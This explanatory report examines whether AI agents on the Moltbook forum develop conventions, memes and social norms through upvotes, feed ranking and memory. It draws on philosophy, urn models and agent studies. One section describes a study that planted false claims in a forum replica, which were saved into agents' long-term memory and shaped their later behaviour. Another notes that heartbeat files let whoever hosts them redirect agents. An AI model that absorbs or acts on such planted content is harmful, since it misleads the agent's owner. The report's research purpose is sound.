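# Emergent norms, memes and feedback loops among AI agents that respond to upvotes

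## What is meant by agents, upvotes, norms and memes

An emergent norm is a shared way of behaving that a group develops through repeated interaction, without a plan or instructions. Human internet forums have many, such as stock titles, abbreviations, in-jokes and unwritten rules about what not to post. In 2026 a large forum appeared where AI agents do the posting, commenting and voting, and researchers began looking for such norms there.

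A forum that counts votes and shows the most approved posts first gives its members a reason to copy what did well, and keeps putting it in front of them. The question is whether agents on such a forum converge on the same ways of writing and behaving and, if they do, whether votes are the reason. Convergence alone would not show that votes caused it, because agents may write alike when they run on the same language model or when their human owners told them what to post. Matching behaviour that follows from an agreement, a common instruction or a directing party is planned coordination rather than emergent behaviour. A habit that every copy of a model had from the start is not emergent either.

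### Agents and what they retain

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot uses a language model to answer a person's message, then waits for the next one. An agent runs the model in a loop with tools. In each round, software gives the model text, carries out the action named in the model's output, such as fetching a page or publishing a comment, and adds the result to the text for the next round. An agent can therefore read a forum, reply and vote without its owner prompting each step.

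Past events can affect an agent's behaviour in only a few ways. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, stay fixed while the agent runs. The context is the text in front of the model at a given moment, which includes its instructions, the posts it has just fetched and its own recent output. This text does not automatically carry over between sessions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session of Claude Code, a coding agent, starts with an empty context, and knowledge carries over through files containing the user's instructions and notes that the model wrote earlier.

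Such files are the agent's stored memory. OpenClaw, the open-source agent software most relevant to this report, also stores memory in files. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that the model keeps only what the software saves to disk and that "there is no hidden state". An older version of the documentation, OpenClaw's *Memory*, describes a daily log and an optional file for things worth keeping longer. The agent reads today's and yesterday's log entries when a session begins.

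Suppose an agent's joke gets forty upvotes on Monday, and the agent's weights are the same on Tuesday. If those upvotes change what the agent posts on Tuesday, they must have done so through text in its context. The agent may have fetched the old post and its vote count, or reread a note in its log that short jokes do well. Or the votes may have moved the joke up the page, and the agent then read other agents' imitations of it.

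### Votes, feeds and memes

An upvote is a single mark of approval, and a downvote is a single mark of disapproval. An agent that reads a post about repairing a broken script can upvote it by sending the site a command that adds one to the post's upvote count. A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so a post with twelve upvotes and two downvotes has a score of ten. Karma is the approval an account has accumulated over time. In the simplest calculation, it is the sum of the account's post scores, so an author whose three posts scored ten, four and one has a karma of fifteen.

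Feed ranking is the rule that determines which posts a reader sees first. If the feed sorts by date, every post is briefly at the top. If it sorts by score, an agent that reads only the first ten posts never sees the eleventh. More agents then see the posts with more votes, which brings those posts still more votes, since no agent upvotes a post it has not seen. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output affects its own next input. Through this loop, a couple of lucky early votes can make the scores of two equally good posts diverge.

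A meme is a phrase, format or idea that spreads by copying, often with changes. For example, one agent might sign off with "back to the void", and a week later others might write "back to the queue" and "back to the logs". A template is a post format that recurs with small variations, such as "Day 12 of running an inbox: what I learned", followed by Day 13 and then another agent's Day 1. Neither term implies that agents have to join in or that others mind if they don't.

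### Conventions

A convention is more than a popular habit. The usual account comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. *Convention for One* (2026), which challenges part of that account, describes it as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

Lewis begins with coordination problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the case of two people who want to meet for dinner and can go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same place and 0 if they do not. Both going to Luigi's is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can do better by changing plans alone, and so is both going to Fabio's. The payoffs favour neither restaurant, but if the pair have met at Luigi's every week for a year, each has an excellent reason to go there.

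Lewis's definition generalises the example. Take a regularity R in how the members of a population act in some recurring situation. R is a convention if:

- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to R;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everyone conform to R, provided that at least all but one do;
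- there is an alternative R′, incompatible with R, to which everyone would prefer general conformity if at least all but one conformed to that instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow occasional exceptions. A convention doesn't require anyone to have agreed to it. In the standard example, Americans drive on the right because other Americans do, and would drive on the left if the others did.

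The clause about R′ captures the idea that conventions are arbitrary, which is hard to apply to language models. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites among Lewis's critics, hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees and depends partly on how likely a solution was to emerge. A thousand agents running on one model might all greet each other with the same phrase. If nearly every copy would have produced that phrase with no other agent around, there was hardly any alternative, and the group had little influence on the match.

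*Convention for One* adds another complication by arguing that a single individual can hold a convention, an arbitrary pattern that coordinates past and future selves. An agent that writes a favourite sign-off into its memory file and rereads the file every morning comes close to having such a convention. Its posts could stay consistent for months without any influence from other agents.

### Social norms

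Nobody in the dinner example is tempted to go to the wrong restaurant, but the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri is interested in rules that people are tempted to break. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), places social norms in "mixed-motive" situations, in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. Her example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

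On Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies, and would prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to follow it (normative expectations). Without normative expectations, a player who expects everyone else to cooperate has every reason to defect. Some people comply only if they also believe that others may punish or reward them. For others the expectation alone is enough, so a social norm can exist without enforcement.

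Believing that others conform is enough reason to follow a convention. Drivers who see everyone keeping to the right do the same to avoid a collision, so the "ought" in "you ought to drive on the right" is advice about safety. Following a rule that a cake be cut into equal parts takes more than this belief, because whoever holds the knife would like a bigger slice. If he takes one, the others will think they have been wronged. Bicchieri treats annoyance and resentment at a breach as the sign that people hold normative expectations.

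A forum could have both conventions and social norms. Suppose authors start the titles of their questions with "Q:". This is a convention, because "Ask:" would work just as well and an author who uses the wrong tag only gets fewer answers. A ban on begging for upvotes would be a social norm, because each author gains by begging, everyone loses when begging fills the feed, and members scold those who beg.

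Conventions tend to become social norms when breaking them harms other people. Bicchieri notes, for example, that people blame a reckless driver because his infraction affects others. Lewis expected something similar. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that even if conventions tend to acquire normative force, that force is not part of what a convention is. Her point also applies to agents. A widely shared habit is not by itself a norm, so anyone who claims to have found a norm needs evidence of expectations or disapproval as well as of uniform behavior.

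Bicchieri treats these beliefs and preferences as dispositions rather than conscious thoughts. The test is what somebody would do if others stopped complying, and we can apply it to a software agent without settling whether the agent believes anything.

Much of what spreads on a forum may be fashion rather than convention in Bicchieri's sense. She calls a fashion a descriptive norm. When Mary Quant introduced the miniskirt in the 1960s, most women took it up only once they sensed that it was fashionable, while the trendsetters, in Bicchieri's model, did not care whether anyone followed. An agent that copies the layout of yesterday's top post is like those followers, and the post's author need not gain anything from being copied. Bicchieri adds that people often join in because they perceive a critical mass, whether or not it exists. A vote count next to every post creates that perception.

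### Moltbook

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Moltbook, a site that opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote there, but humans may watch. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built it with his agent, Clawd Clawderberg. Goodwin (2026), a law firm that worked on the site's later sale, lists Ben Parr as co-creator. Fortune (2026) reported that many of the agents use OpenClaw.

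*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) describes how the design closely follows Reddit's. An agent posts in a submolt, a topic community like a subreddit, such as m/gaming. Other agents vote and comment on the post, and replies to comments form a tree. The feed can rank posts by score. Agents can also subscribe to submolts, follow one another and collect karma.

An owner enrols an agent by sending it a link to a file called skill.md. The software developer Simon Willison, who described the procedure in the site's first days, noted that this file also makes the agent download a second one, heartbeat.md. The heartbeat is a scheduled check-in, about every half hour by Schlicht's account, when the agent fetches a list of steps and carries them out. Whoever hosts the list can therefore change what the agents do. ClawHub, a registry of OpenClaw add-ons, flagged this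 risk in its scan of a Moltbook skill.

Moltbook's size depends heavily on what one counts. Willison saw 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts on the site's own counter on 30 January. According to Platformer, the site claimed 1.5 million agents five days after Schlicht began work, but they had posted only about 124,000 times. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.6 million registered agents for 12 February. These totals are poor measures of a community. In data from 27 January to 6 October, De Marzo and colleagues found only 184,909 agents that had posted or commented. They also cite the security firm Wiz, which traced the 1.5 million early accounts to about 17,000 people.

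Their collection holds 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments across 33,324 submolts. Spam bots had flooded 33,578 of the posts, under 1% of the total, and those threads contain roughly 10 million comments, about half of all comments collected. De Marzo and colleagues exclude these threads from their analyses.

The number of active agents peaked at around 124,000 a week during the launch, then fell more than tenfold. By early October the site was still receiving roughly 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of newly active agents. The remaining population is small and busy, and its average active agent posts more than five times a week. A study that uses data from February describes a rather different population.

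Meta, the parent company of Facebook, agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Meta announced that Schlicht and Parr would join its Superintelligence Labs, according to DW. As of December 2026, Meta still owns the site and keeps it running.

Downvotes make up 0.31% of the 13.5 million Moltbook votes that De Marzo and colleagues examined, so a post's score is in practice a count of its upvotes. Upvotes on Moltbook grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, which means that a thread with ten times the comments has about six times the upvotes. On Reddit the two grow roughly in proportion. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations for the difference, including hidden downvotes and the author's standing, but ruled out all four, and the cause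 is unknown.

Upvotes are also concentrated on a small share of posts. Li and colleagues cite an analysis by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. A feedback loop between votes and visibility would produce a pattern like this, but so would a site where most posts are not worth an upvote.

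## How a vote can change what agents write

A vote can affect what agents write later only if it reaches a text that some agent reads, a training run, or a person who instructs an agent. That leaves five causal routes:

1. The agent sees its own scores and imitates its successes.
2. Ranking puts high-scoring posts in front of other agents, which imitate them.
3. The agent saves a note about what worked and rereads it later.
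4. A developer trains the model on votes or engagement, which changes the weights.
5. A human owner sees the votes and rewrites the agent's instructions.

Several of these can operate at once, but they need different things to be true.

### An agent reads its own scores

Suppose an agent has published ten posts, some as lists and some as stories. At its next check-in, it fetches the posts and their scores. The lists scored higher, so it writes another list.

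To learn from votes which format scores better, an agent must have tried more than one. The scores must also reflect the format rather than luck. Finally, they must influence what the model writes, which is hard to establish.

Psychologists call the human version reward learning. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, looked for it in about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three hobby forums. They modelled posting the way others had modelled rats pressing a lever for food. In their model, a post that comes a time τ after the previous one has the net value

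R − C/τ − R̄τ

where R is the likes it receives, C is the user's effort cost and R̄ is the average reward rate the user has come to expect. Posting in quick succession takes effort, which makes C/τ large. Waiting also has a cost, R̄τ, because the user could have been earning likes in the meantime. The two costs together are smallest when τ = √(C/R̄), so a user whose expected reward rate quadruples should post twice as often.

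On Instagram, people waited about 18% (eight hours) less between posts when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. Something else, such as a holiday, could increase both posting and likes, so Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they set the likes themselves. They had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and gave each post 0–9 likes in one half of the session and 10–19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

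These results concern when people post. Lindström and colleagues left the content of posts to future research. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied one kind of content, moral outrage, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). In the tweet histories of 7,331 people, a doubling of the likes and shares for outraged tweets predicted 2–3% more outrage on the next day of tweeting. The effect was small, and smaller still for people with a long history of tweeting. In a simulated Twitter where outraged tweets earned more likes, participants chose them more and more often over 30 trials, but the experimenters had given them an incentive to maximise likes. An agent on a forum has such an incentive only if its instructions or training supply it.

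Researchers disagree on whether a language model learns from scores in its context. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt a task repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in the prompt, each marked with the word "Reward" and a number. They also told the model to try something different or to improve on its best answers. Over many rounds, its answers improved on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science tasks, and it performed worse without the rewards. They conclude that the model was doing reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error to increase reward, without any change to its weights.

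Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether rewards mattered by reversing them so that the worst attempts had the best marks, replacing them with random numbers, or deleting them. The model improved almost as much as it did with true rewards. In a second test, six models received five fixed attempts at each coding problem. The attempts helped in 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem, and true rewards beat both kinds of false reward in only 14 of those. This count favours their conclusion, since a tie is counted as the reward making no difference.

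Kwon and colleagues' measurements of copying are more informative. When they gave a model only the problem, 16.3% of its programs happened to match one of ten earlier attempts. When they also showed it those attempts, without any rewards, 34.3% did. Adding the true rewards raised the rate at which the model reproduced the best attempt from 1.8% to 3.0%, and lowered the rate for the worst from 3.1% to 2.5%. The rewards therefore shifted copying toward the best attempt and away from the worst, but this effect was small compared with that of seeing the attempts at all.

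Song and colleagues used different models and tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement, and neither group tested upvotes on forum posts. The six models in the later study were also small or mid-range, and stronger ones may make more use of a score. If Kwon and colleagues' finding also holds for forum agents, an agent that rereads its own posts will tend to repeat itself whether or not anyone upvoted them, and its growing consistency would look like learning from votes.

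### Other agents read what ranks highly

Ranking can change what agents write even if they ignore scores. Agents that arrive later read the posts that early votes moved to the top and write similar ones. The low-scoring posts never enter their context.

A Moltbook skill file hosted by Implexa gives a command that fetches 25 posts sorted by "hot", with "new" and "top" as the other options. Votes have little effect on what an agent writes if it sorts by "new", or if it writes from a fixed set of instructions and reads the feed only to leave comments. Votes also spread a successful feature only if other agents can copy it. A title template is easy to copy, but a post that did well because its author had found a serious bug gives imitators little to reuse.

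People learn from feeds. Before the trials in Brady and colleagues' experiment, participants scrolled through twelve tweets from their supposed new network. They then chose their first tweet before receiving any likes. If three quarters of the tweets in the feed were outraged, the odds were about five to one that they would choose an outraged tweet. If all twelve were neutral, the odds were 1.7 to one in favour of a neutral tweet. Participants who had seen the outraged feed then learned less from their own likes, perhaps because the likes added little to what they already knew.

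Agents, too, seem more likely to copy from the feed than to learn from their own scores, because copying needs only a tendency to reproduce examples, which Kwon and colleagues measured. Their models were copying programs, though, and a forum agent has more freedom to write something else.

### The agent saves a lesson

A vote can affect what an agent writes in later sessions only if the agent saves what it learned to a file. For example, an agent might notice that a post did well, write "short titles work" in its notes, and read that line in its next session. It can then keep writing short titles without any further votes. The habit may also be based on very little evidence. If the agent drew the lesson from three posts and then stopped writing long titles, it will never collect the evidence that would correct it.

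In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether what agents read on a forum ends up in such files. They built MissClaw, a closed replica of Moltbook, and let OpenClaw agents browse it during their heartbeats. In the January 2026 version of OpenClaw they used, a heartbeat ran in the same session as the owner's conversation. When the session grew too long, the software condensed it. Depending on the settings, a model first chose which parts to save to long-term memory.

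Zhang and colleagues planted false claims about software security, finance and academic references. Routine saving moved the claims into long-term memory in up to 91% of cases, and they influenced the agent's behaviour in a later session in up to 76%, depending on the condition. The study tested factual claims rather than lessons about style, but it shows that what an agent reads in a feed can be saved to memory and affect its later behaviour. A saved note can also lose its source, so that the agent later treats something it read in a stranger's post as its own knowledge.

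### A developer trains on votes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts a model's weights to raise the expected reward. To use votes as the reward, someone has to collect posts and their scores, turn the scores into a training signal, train the model and deploy the new weights. An agent's owner who rents the model from a company normally cannot do any of this, so the votes would have to reach the company or someone who trains an open model.

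A change in the weights would spread a habit to many more agents than a change in one agent's notes. Every agent running on the new version would have the habit, including agents that have never visited the forum, and hiding the scores would not remove it. The habit would also be hard to classify, because it may have begun in votes among agents, but a new agent would have it from the start, and an observer who saw only that agent would rightly call it a habit of the model.

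### An owner edits the instructions

The owner, rather than the agent, can learn from the votes. She might check her agent's karma, see that its confessional posts do better than its technical ones, and add "write more personally" to its instructions. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenClaw keeps an agent's persona in SOUL.md and its instructions for behaviour in AGENTS.md. The agent can edit these files too, so a change to them doesn't show whether the owner or the agent made it.

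This route requires an owner who pays attention and cares about votes. The findings of Lindström and of Brady apply more directly here than to any software, because the learner is a person. One owner can also change how many accounts write. By Wiz's count, the people behind Moltbook's early accounts averaged almost ninety each. If one person edits a template and ninety agents change their style on the same afternoon, the change may look like a fashion spreading among the agents.

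The site's operator can have an even wider effect, without any votes, by changing the heartbeat instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) traces the agents' behaviour to these instructions.

### How fast a better format spreads

Take two formats. Posts in format A earn 3 upvotes each and posts in format B earn 2. If agents copy formats in proportion to the votes each has collected, and x is A's share of posts in one round, its share in the next is

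x′ = 3x / (3x + 2(1 − x))

Suppose 10 of 100 posts use format A and the other 90 use format B. The A posts collect 30 votes and the B posts collect 180. If each format's share of the next round's posts equals its share of the votes, 14.3% of those posts will use A, because it received 30 of the 210 votes.

The pattern is easier to see in odds, the ratio of A posts to B posts. Each round multiplies the odds by 3/2. The odds start at 1 to 9 and reach 1.27 to 1 after six rounds, so more than half of the posts are then A posts.

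This assumes that every post responds to votes. If only 5% do, and owners' instructions or the model's own habits keep the other 95% at the previous round's mix, the first-round gain drops from 4.3 percentage points to 0.2.

| Round | A's share if all posts respond | A's share if 5% respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 10.9% |
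| 5 | 45.8% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 55.9% | 11.3% |

At that rate, A needs about a hundred rounds to reach half. A researcher could easily miss the change, because in a random sample of 1,000 posts, chance alone typically moves a share of 10% up or down by about one point, several times the gain in any of these rounds. A null result over a few weeks therefore can't rule out a weak response to votes. A weak response can still matter if the forum lasts long enough and A keeps its advantage, but readers could tire of A as it spreads, and the 3-to-2 ratio would then shrink.

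### When neither format is better

If both formats earn 2 votes a post, the formula gives x′ = x and nothing changes. But the formula leaves out the feedback loop between votes and visibility, which can still put one of two equally good formats far ahead.

The simplest model of this is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. In a forum, each colour is a format and each ball is a vote. An agent comes across a format with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far, and upvotes it.

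The first draw moves the winner's share from 1/2 to 2/3, or 17 percentage points. A vote cast when the count is 50 to 50 moves the share by half a point. The shares therefore settle down, but at a level set by chance. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Half the time, one of two identical formats ends with more than three quarters of the votes. The format that got the first vote finishes ahead three times out of four.

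If each format starts with ten votes instead of one, the chance that either ends above three quarters falls from a half to under 2%. A site would get much of this benefit by showing new posts to many readers before ranking them.

In the basic urn, attention grows in proportion to votes. On a real page it may grow faster, because a post that moves from eleventh place to tenth may gain all the readers who stop at ten. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) analyses urns in which a colour's chance of getting the next ball is proportional to nᵖ, where n is the number of balls it already has. If one format leads by two votes to one, its chance of getting the next vote is 59% when p is 0.5, 67% when p is 1, and 80% when p is 2. The shares eventually even out if p is below 1, but if p is above 1, one format eventually gets every later vote.

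Oliveira explains this monopoly by giving each format its own clock, which rings whenever that format gets a vote. The wait between a format's nth vote and its next is random and averages 1/nᵖ. When p is 2, the average waits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so a format left to itself would collect infinitely many votes in a finite time. One format gets there first, and the other, which has only finitely many votes by then, never receives another. When p is 1, the average waits add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so both formats keep collecting votes forever.

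The monopoly can take a long time to arrive. After n votes, the chance that the trailing format still has, say, 40% of the total shrinks only as n to the power 1 − p. With p at 1.5, it takes a hundred times as many votes to make that chance ten times smaller. But a format with 52% of a very large number of votes will almost certainly never fall back to 51%. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) covers a wider class of feedback rules and finds intermediate, hierarchical outcomes when feedback is close to proportional.

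The exponent of 0.79 found on Moltbook is not an estimate of p, since it relates upvotes to comments across threads.

A forum's history can't be rerun. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running several histories side by side. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero.

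In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a random order, so the visible counts were the only influence. In the second, the most downloaded songs came first. In both, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Which songs became hits also varied between worlds. Sorting by downloads increased both the inequality and this variation.

Quality still mattered, since songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly elsewhere and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the experimenters inverted the popularity counts that participants saw. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but the inversion did not become real for the market as a whole.

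This is strong evidence that visibility and approval reinforce each other, at least among people. It doesn't show that authors change their work in response, because the 48 songs stayed the same throughout.

### A feed can change although no agent does

The same can happen on a forum where 50 agents always use format A and 50 always use format B. Ranking by votes can fill the first page with posts in format A even though no agent has changed how it writes.

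The mix of new posts can also change. Suppose that agents with more upvotes leave 18% less time between posts, the difference that Lindström and colleagues found on Instagram. The A agents then write 1.22 posts for each post by a B agent, and A's share rises from 50% to 55%. Or suppose that a third of the owners of B agents get bored with low scores and switch their agents off. If the rest post at equal rates, A's share is now 60%. This is selection, in which votes change the average by affecting which agents are visible, active or still running.

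The copying formula describes this case equally well. If the number of agents using each format grows in proportion to its votes, A's share still rises from 10% to 14.3% in the first round and passes half in the sixth, so a researcher cannot tell from the shape of the curve whether agents learned.

The difference affects whether the result counts as a convention. In Lewis's account, people follow a convention because others do. An agent that has always written in format A, and would keep doing so if everyone else switched to B, isn't following a convention, even if every post on the front page uses A. Selection alone can produce a uniform forum whose members pay no attention to one another.

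To separate the two effects, researchers have to follow individual agents. If agents learn from votes, the same agent should use A more often after it or others have received upvotes for A. If votes only affect which agents stay, each agent's habits should remain the same while the population changes. Because so many agents left Moltbook after its launch, comparing the front page in February with the front page in October would mix the two effects.

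## Telling an unplanned convention from planned coordination

Records of individual agents can show that many of them changed in the same way, but not why. Imagine that 200 agents on a forum begin to end their posts with the tag "~fin" within the same two weeks. None of them had used it before, and "~end" or "~done" would have served as well. There are at least five possible explanations:

- One agent happened to use the tag, others read its posts and copied it, and a convention grew.
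- The agents agreed on the tag, for instance in a thread where one of them proposed it.
- The agents received a common instruction, such as a new line in a skill file that they all fetch.
- The agents learned the same habit in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, and something recently brought it out.
- One person runs all the accounts and told them to use the tag.

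Only copying would make the tag an emergent convention. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | If history starts again | If agents cannot see one another | In an agent alone, before contact | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Another tag may win | No shared tag | Tag is rare | From post to reader |
| Agreement | Another tag may win | No shared tag | Tag is rare | Among agents that saw the proposal |
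| Common instruction | Same tag | Tag still appears | Appears once the agent has the file | Everywhere, at the next check-in |
| Habit from pretraining | Same tag | Tag still appears | Tag is common | Wherever the model runs |
| One owner | Same tag, if the owner's choice is fixed | Tag still appears | Appears under the owner's instructions | Across the owner's accounts |

More than one explanation can hold at once, as the tests below will show for "~fin".

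### Searching for a message, a file or an owner

The easiest test is to look for a text or a person that explains why the agents behave alike. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) uses four signs that Moltbook accounts share an operator: identical text under different names, activity in the same ten-minute windows, names that differ only by a number, and accounts that reply to themselves. At least one sign appeared in 13.7% of 27,270 agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) instead examines how regularly an agent posts. None of these signs is proof, since a popular skill file could also make unrelated accounts publish identical text.

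Suppose 200 accounts sign off with "~fin", and a search traces 40 of them to one owner, who wrote "sign off with ~fin" in those accounts' persona files. The search finds no sign of planning for the other 160, but this is weak evidence against a plan because most owners' files and private messages are not public.

Similarity alone is weak evidence of a plan. Methods for finding coordinated accounts on human networks assume that genuine users act independently, so unexpected similarity suggests coordination, as *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) explains. Agents that share a model break this assumption. Finding coordination also doesn't show whether it is deceptive. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that activists may coordinate authentically, and reports that researchers have had only limited success in distinguishing authentic from inauthentic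 coordination.

### Testing agents alone

Next, the researcher restores the 160 unexplained agents to their state before the tag appeared and has each write ten posts with an empty feed. Only 4 of the 1,600 posts end with "~fin", so the agents did not already have the habit.

The agents may still have preferred one tag from the start. The researcher asks each agent to choose one of the three tags, shown in shuffled order, and 96 choose "~fin", 40 "~end" and 24 "~done". Two agents drawn at random would choose the same tag 44% of the time, against about 33% if the tags were equally popular. A preference like this can decide which tag becomes the convention once agents start using tags.

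Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, measured such matches in more than 20 models, using questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told simply to pick an answer, the models matched more often than people did, although they had no reason to match. Models from the same family matched even more often. When told to coordinate with an unseen partner, the models kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where some answers depended on subtle cultural context.

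Agents can also match because they see the options in the same order. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had randomly paired agents choose from a list of ten names, with a reward for choosing the same one. With five of the twelve models, all of the first twenty pairs matched on the first name in the list. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the same five models still converged on one name, but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the minimum the experiment's rule could detect. The shared order had hidden a slower process of adjustment. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger ones.

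Researchers also dispute whether such games show anything new. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may only be reproducing published experiments. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) deny this in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*.

### Hiding agents from one another and starting again

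The researcher now puts all 200 agents in a closed copy of the forum and runs the two weeks twice. With a normal feed, 130 of the 160 take up "~fin". When each agent can see only its own posts, only 3 of them do. The tag therefore spreads only when agents can see each other's posts.

The hiding has to begin before the tag appears, because an agent that has already saved "end with ~fin" in its notes may continue with no one to copy. Swapping memories between agents can reveal whether this is happening. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) found that an agent given another's accumulated memory moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's behaviour. Swapping the persona instructions had almost as large an effect.

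Repeated runs show how much of the outcome was due to chance. With the owner's 40 accounts present, "~fin" becomes the most common tag among the other 160 accounts in 19 of 20 runs. Without the owner's accounts, "~fin" becomes the most common in seven runs, "~end" in three and "~done" in one, and no tag catches on in the other nine. The owner deliberately started the convention and largely determined which tag spread, but the other agents copied it without a plan.

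An outcome that recurs in every run suggests an instruction or a habit but does not prove one. Alisch and colleagues ran the same world of 50 agents ten times. The agents had personas and memories but no assigned goals, and in every run their wide early contacts shrank to a few lasting pairs. Some of the same pairs formed in several runs, more often than the agents' general sociability could explain. Nobody had assigned these pairs, so interaction can produce repeatable results when the agents' stable traits favour them. However, the recurrence exceeded the stricter baseline only in the main setup, not with the other models and sets of personas.

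### Following exposure

On a live forum, the researcher has to look instead at who saw the tag before using it. Suppose that 30% of the agents whose feeds contained "~fin" adopt it within a week, against 3% of the rest. Copying could explain the gap, but so could something else that agents reading the same posts have in common. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that researchers generally cannot separate influence from the tendency of similar individuals to form ties by observation alone, unless they make strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds shared surroundings as another source of error. On an agent forum, readers of a coding submolt might all run the same model and install the same skill file.

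The site's operator could test whether agents are copying the tag from each other's posts by hiding it from a random half of the agents. The two halves would differ only by chance in their models, owners and files, so a large gap in adoption would be good evidence of copying.

Speed is a less reliable clue. A change in a file that agents fetch every half hour can reach all of them in half an hour, while a habit that agents copy from each other usually takes longer to spread. But a post at the top of the feed can also reach most agents within one check-in, and a shared instruction can seem to spread gradually if owners update their software on different days.

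### Making deviation pay

To test whether agents write "~fin" because others do, the researcher can switch 150 of the 160 agents to "~end". If the remaining ten soon switch too, their use of the tag depended on the others. Agents with a fixed habit or instruction would keep writing "~fin".

She can also reward posts that leave the tag out. Agents that forgo the reward and keep the tag might have a social norm, an agreement that they enforce, or an instruction that outweighs the reward. They might also not respond to the reward at all. The coding models that Kwon and colleagues tested responded only weakly to scores, so the researcher should first check that the same reward changes some other behavior in her agents. In one version of Bin Tareaf's naming game, conventions formed even though agents gained by choosing different names, so matching can't have been a sensible response to the payoffs.

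### Whether a group is more than its parts

The tests so far check whether agents behave alike, but a group can also coordinate by having its members do different things. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) introduces a statistical test for this kind of coordination.

The test uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and a lamp lights if they choose differently. One agent's choice reveals nothing about the lamp, but the two choices together determine its state, so they provide one bit of information about it. Information available only from the parts together is called synergy. If the agents instead always made the same choice, and the lamp lit when they chose 1, either agent's choice would provide the whole bit and the other would add nothing,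 which is called redundancy.

Riedl's broadest measure is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where I is mutual information, V is a measurement of the whole group, Xₖ is the behaviour of agent k, and t is the round. A positive S means that the state of the group predicts its next state better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up. A second measure looks for synergy in pairs of agents. Riedl compares the results with shuffled data. Exchanging guesses between agents within a round destroys any stable roles, while reordering blocks of rounds disrupts the way their guesses fit together over time.

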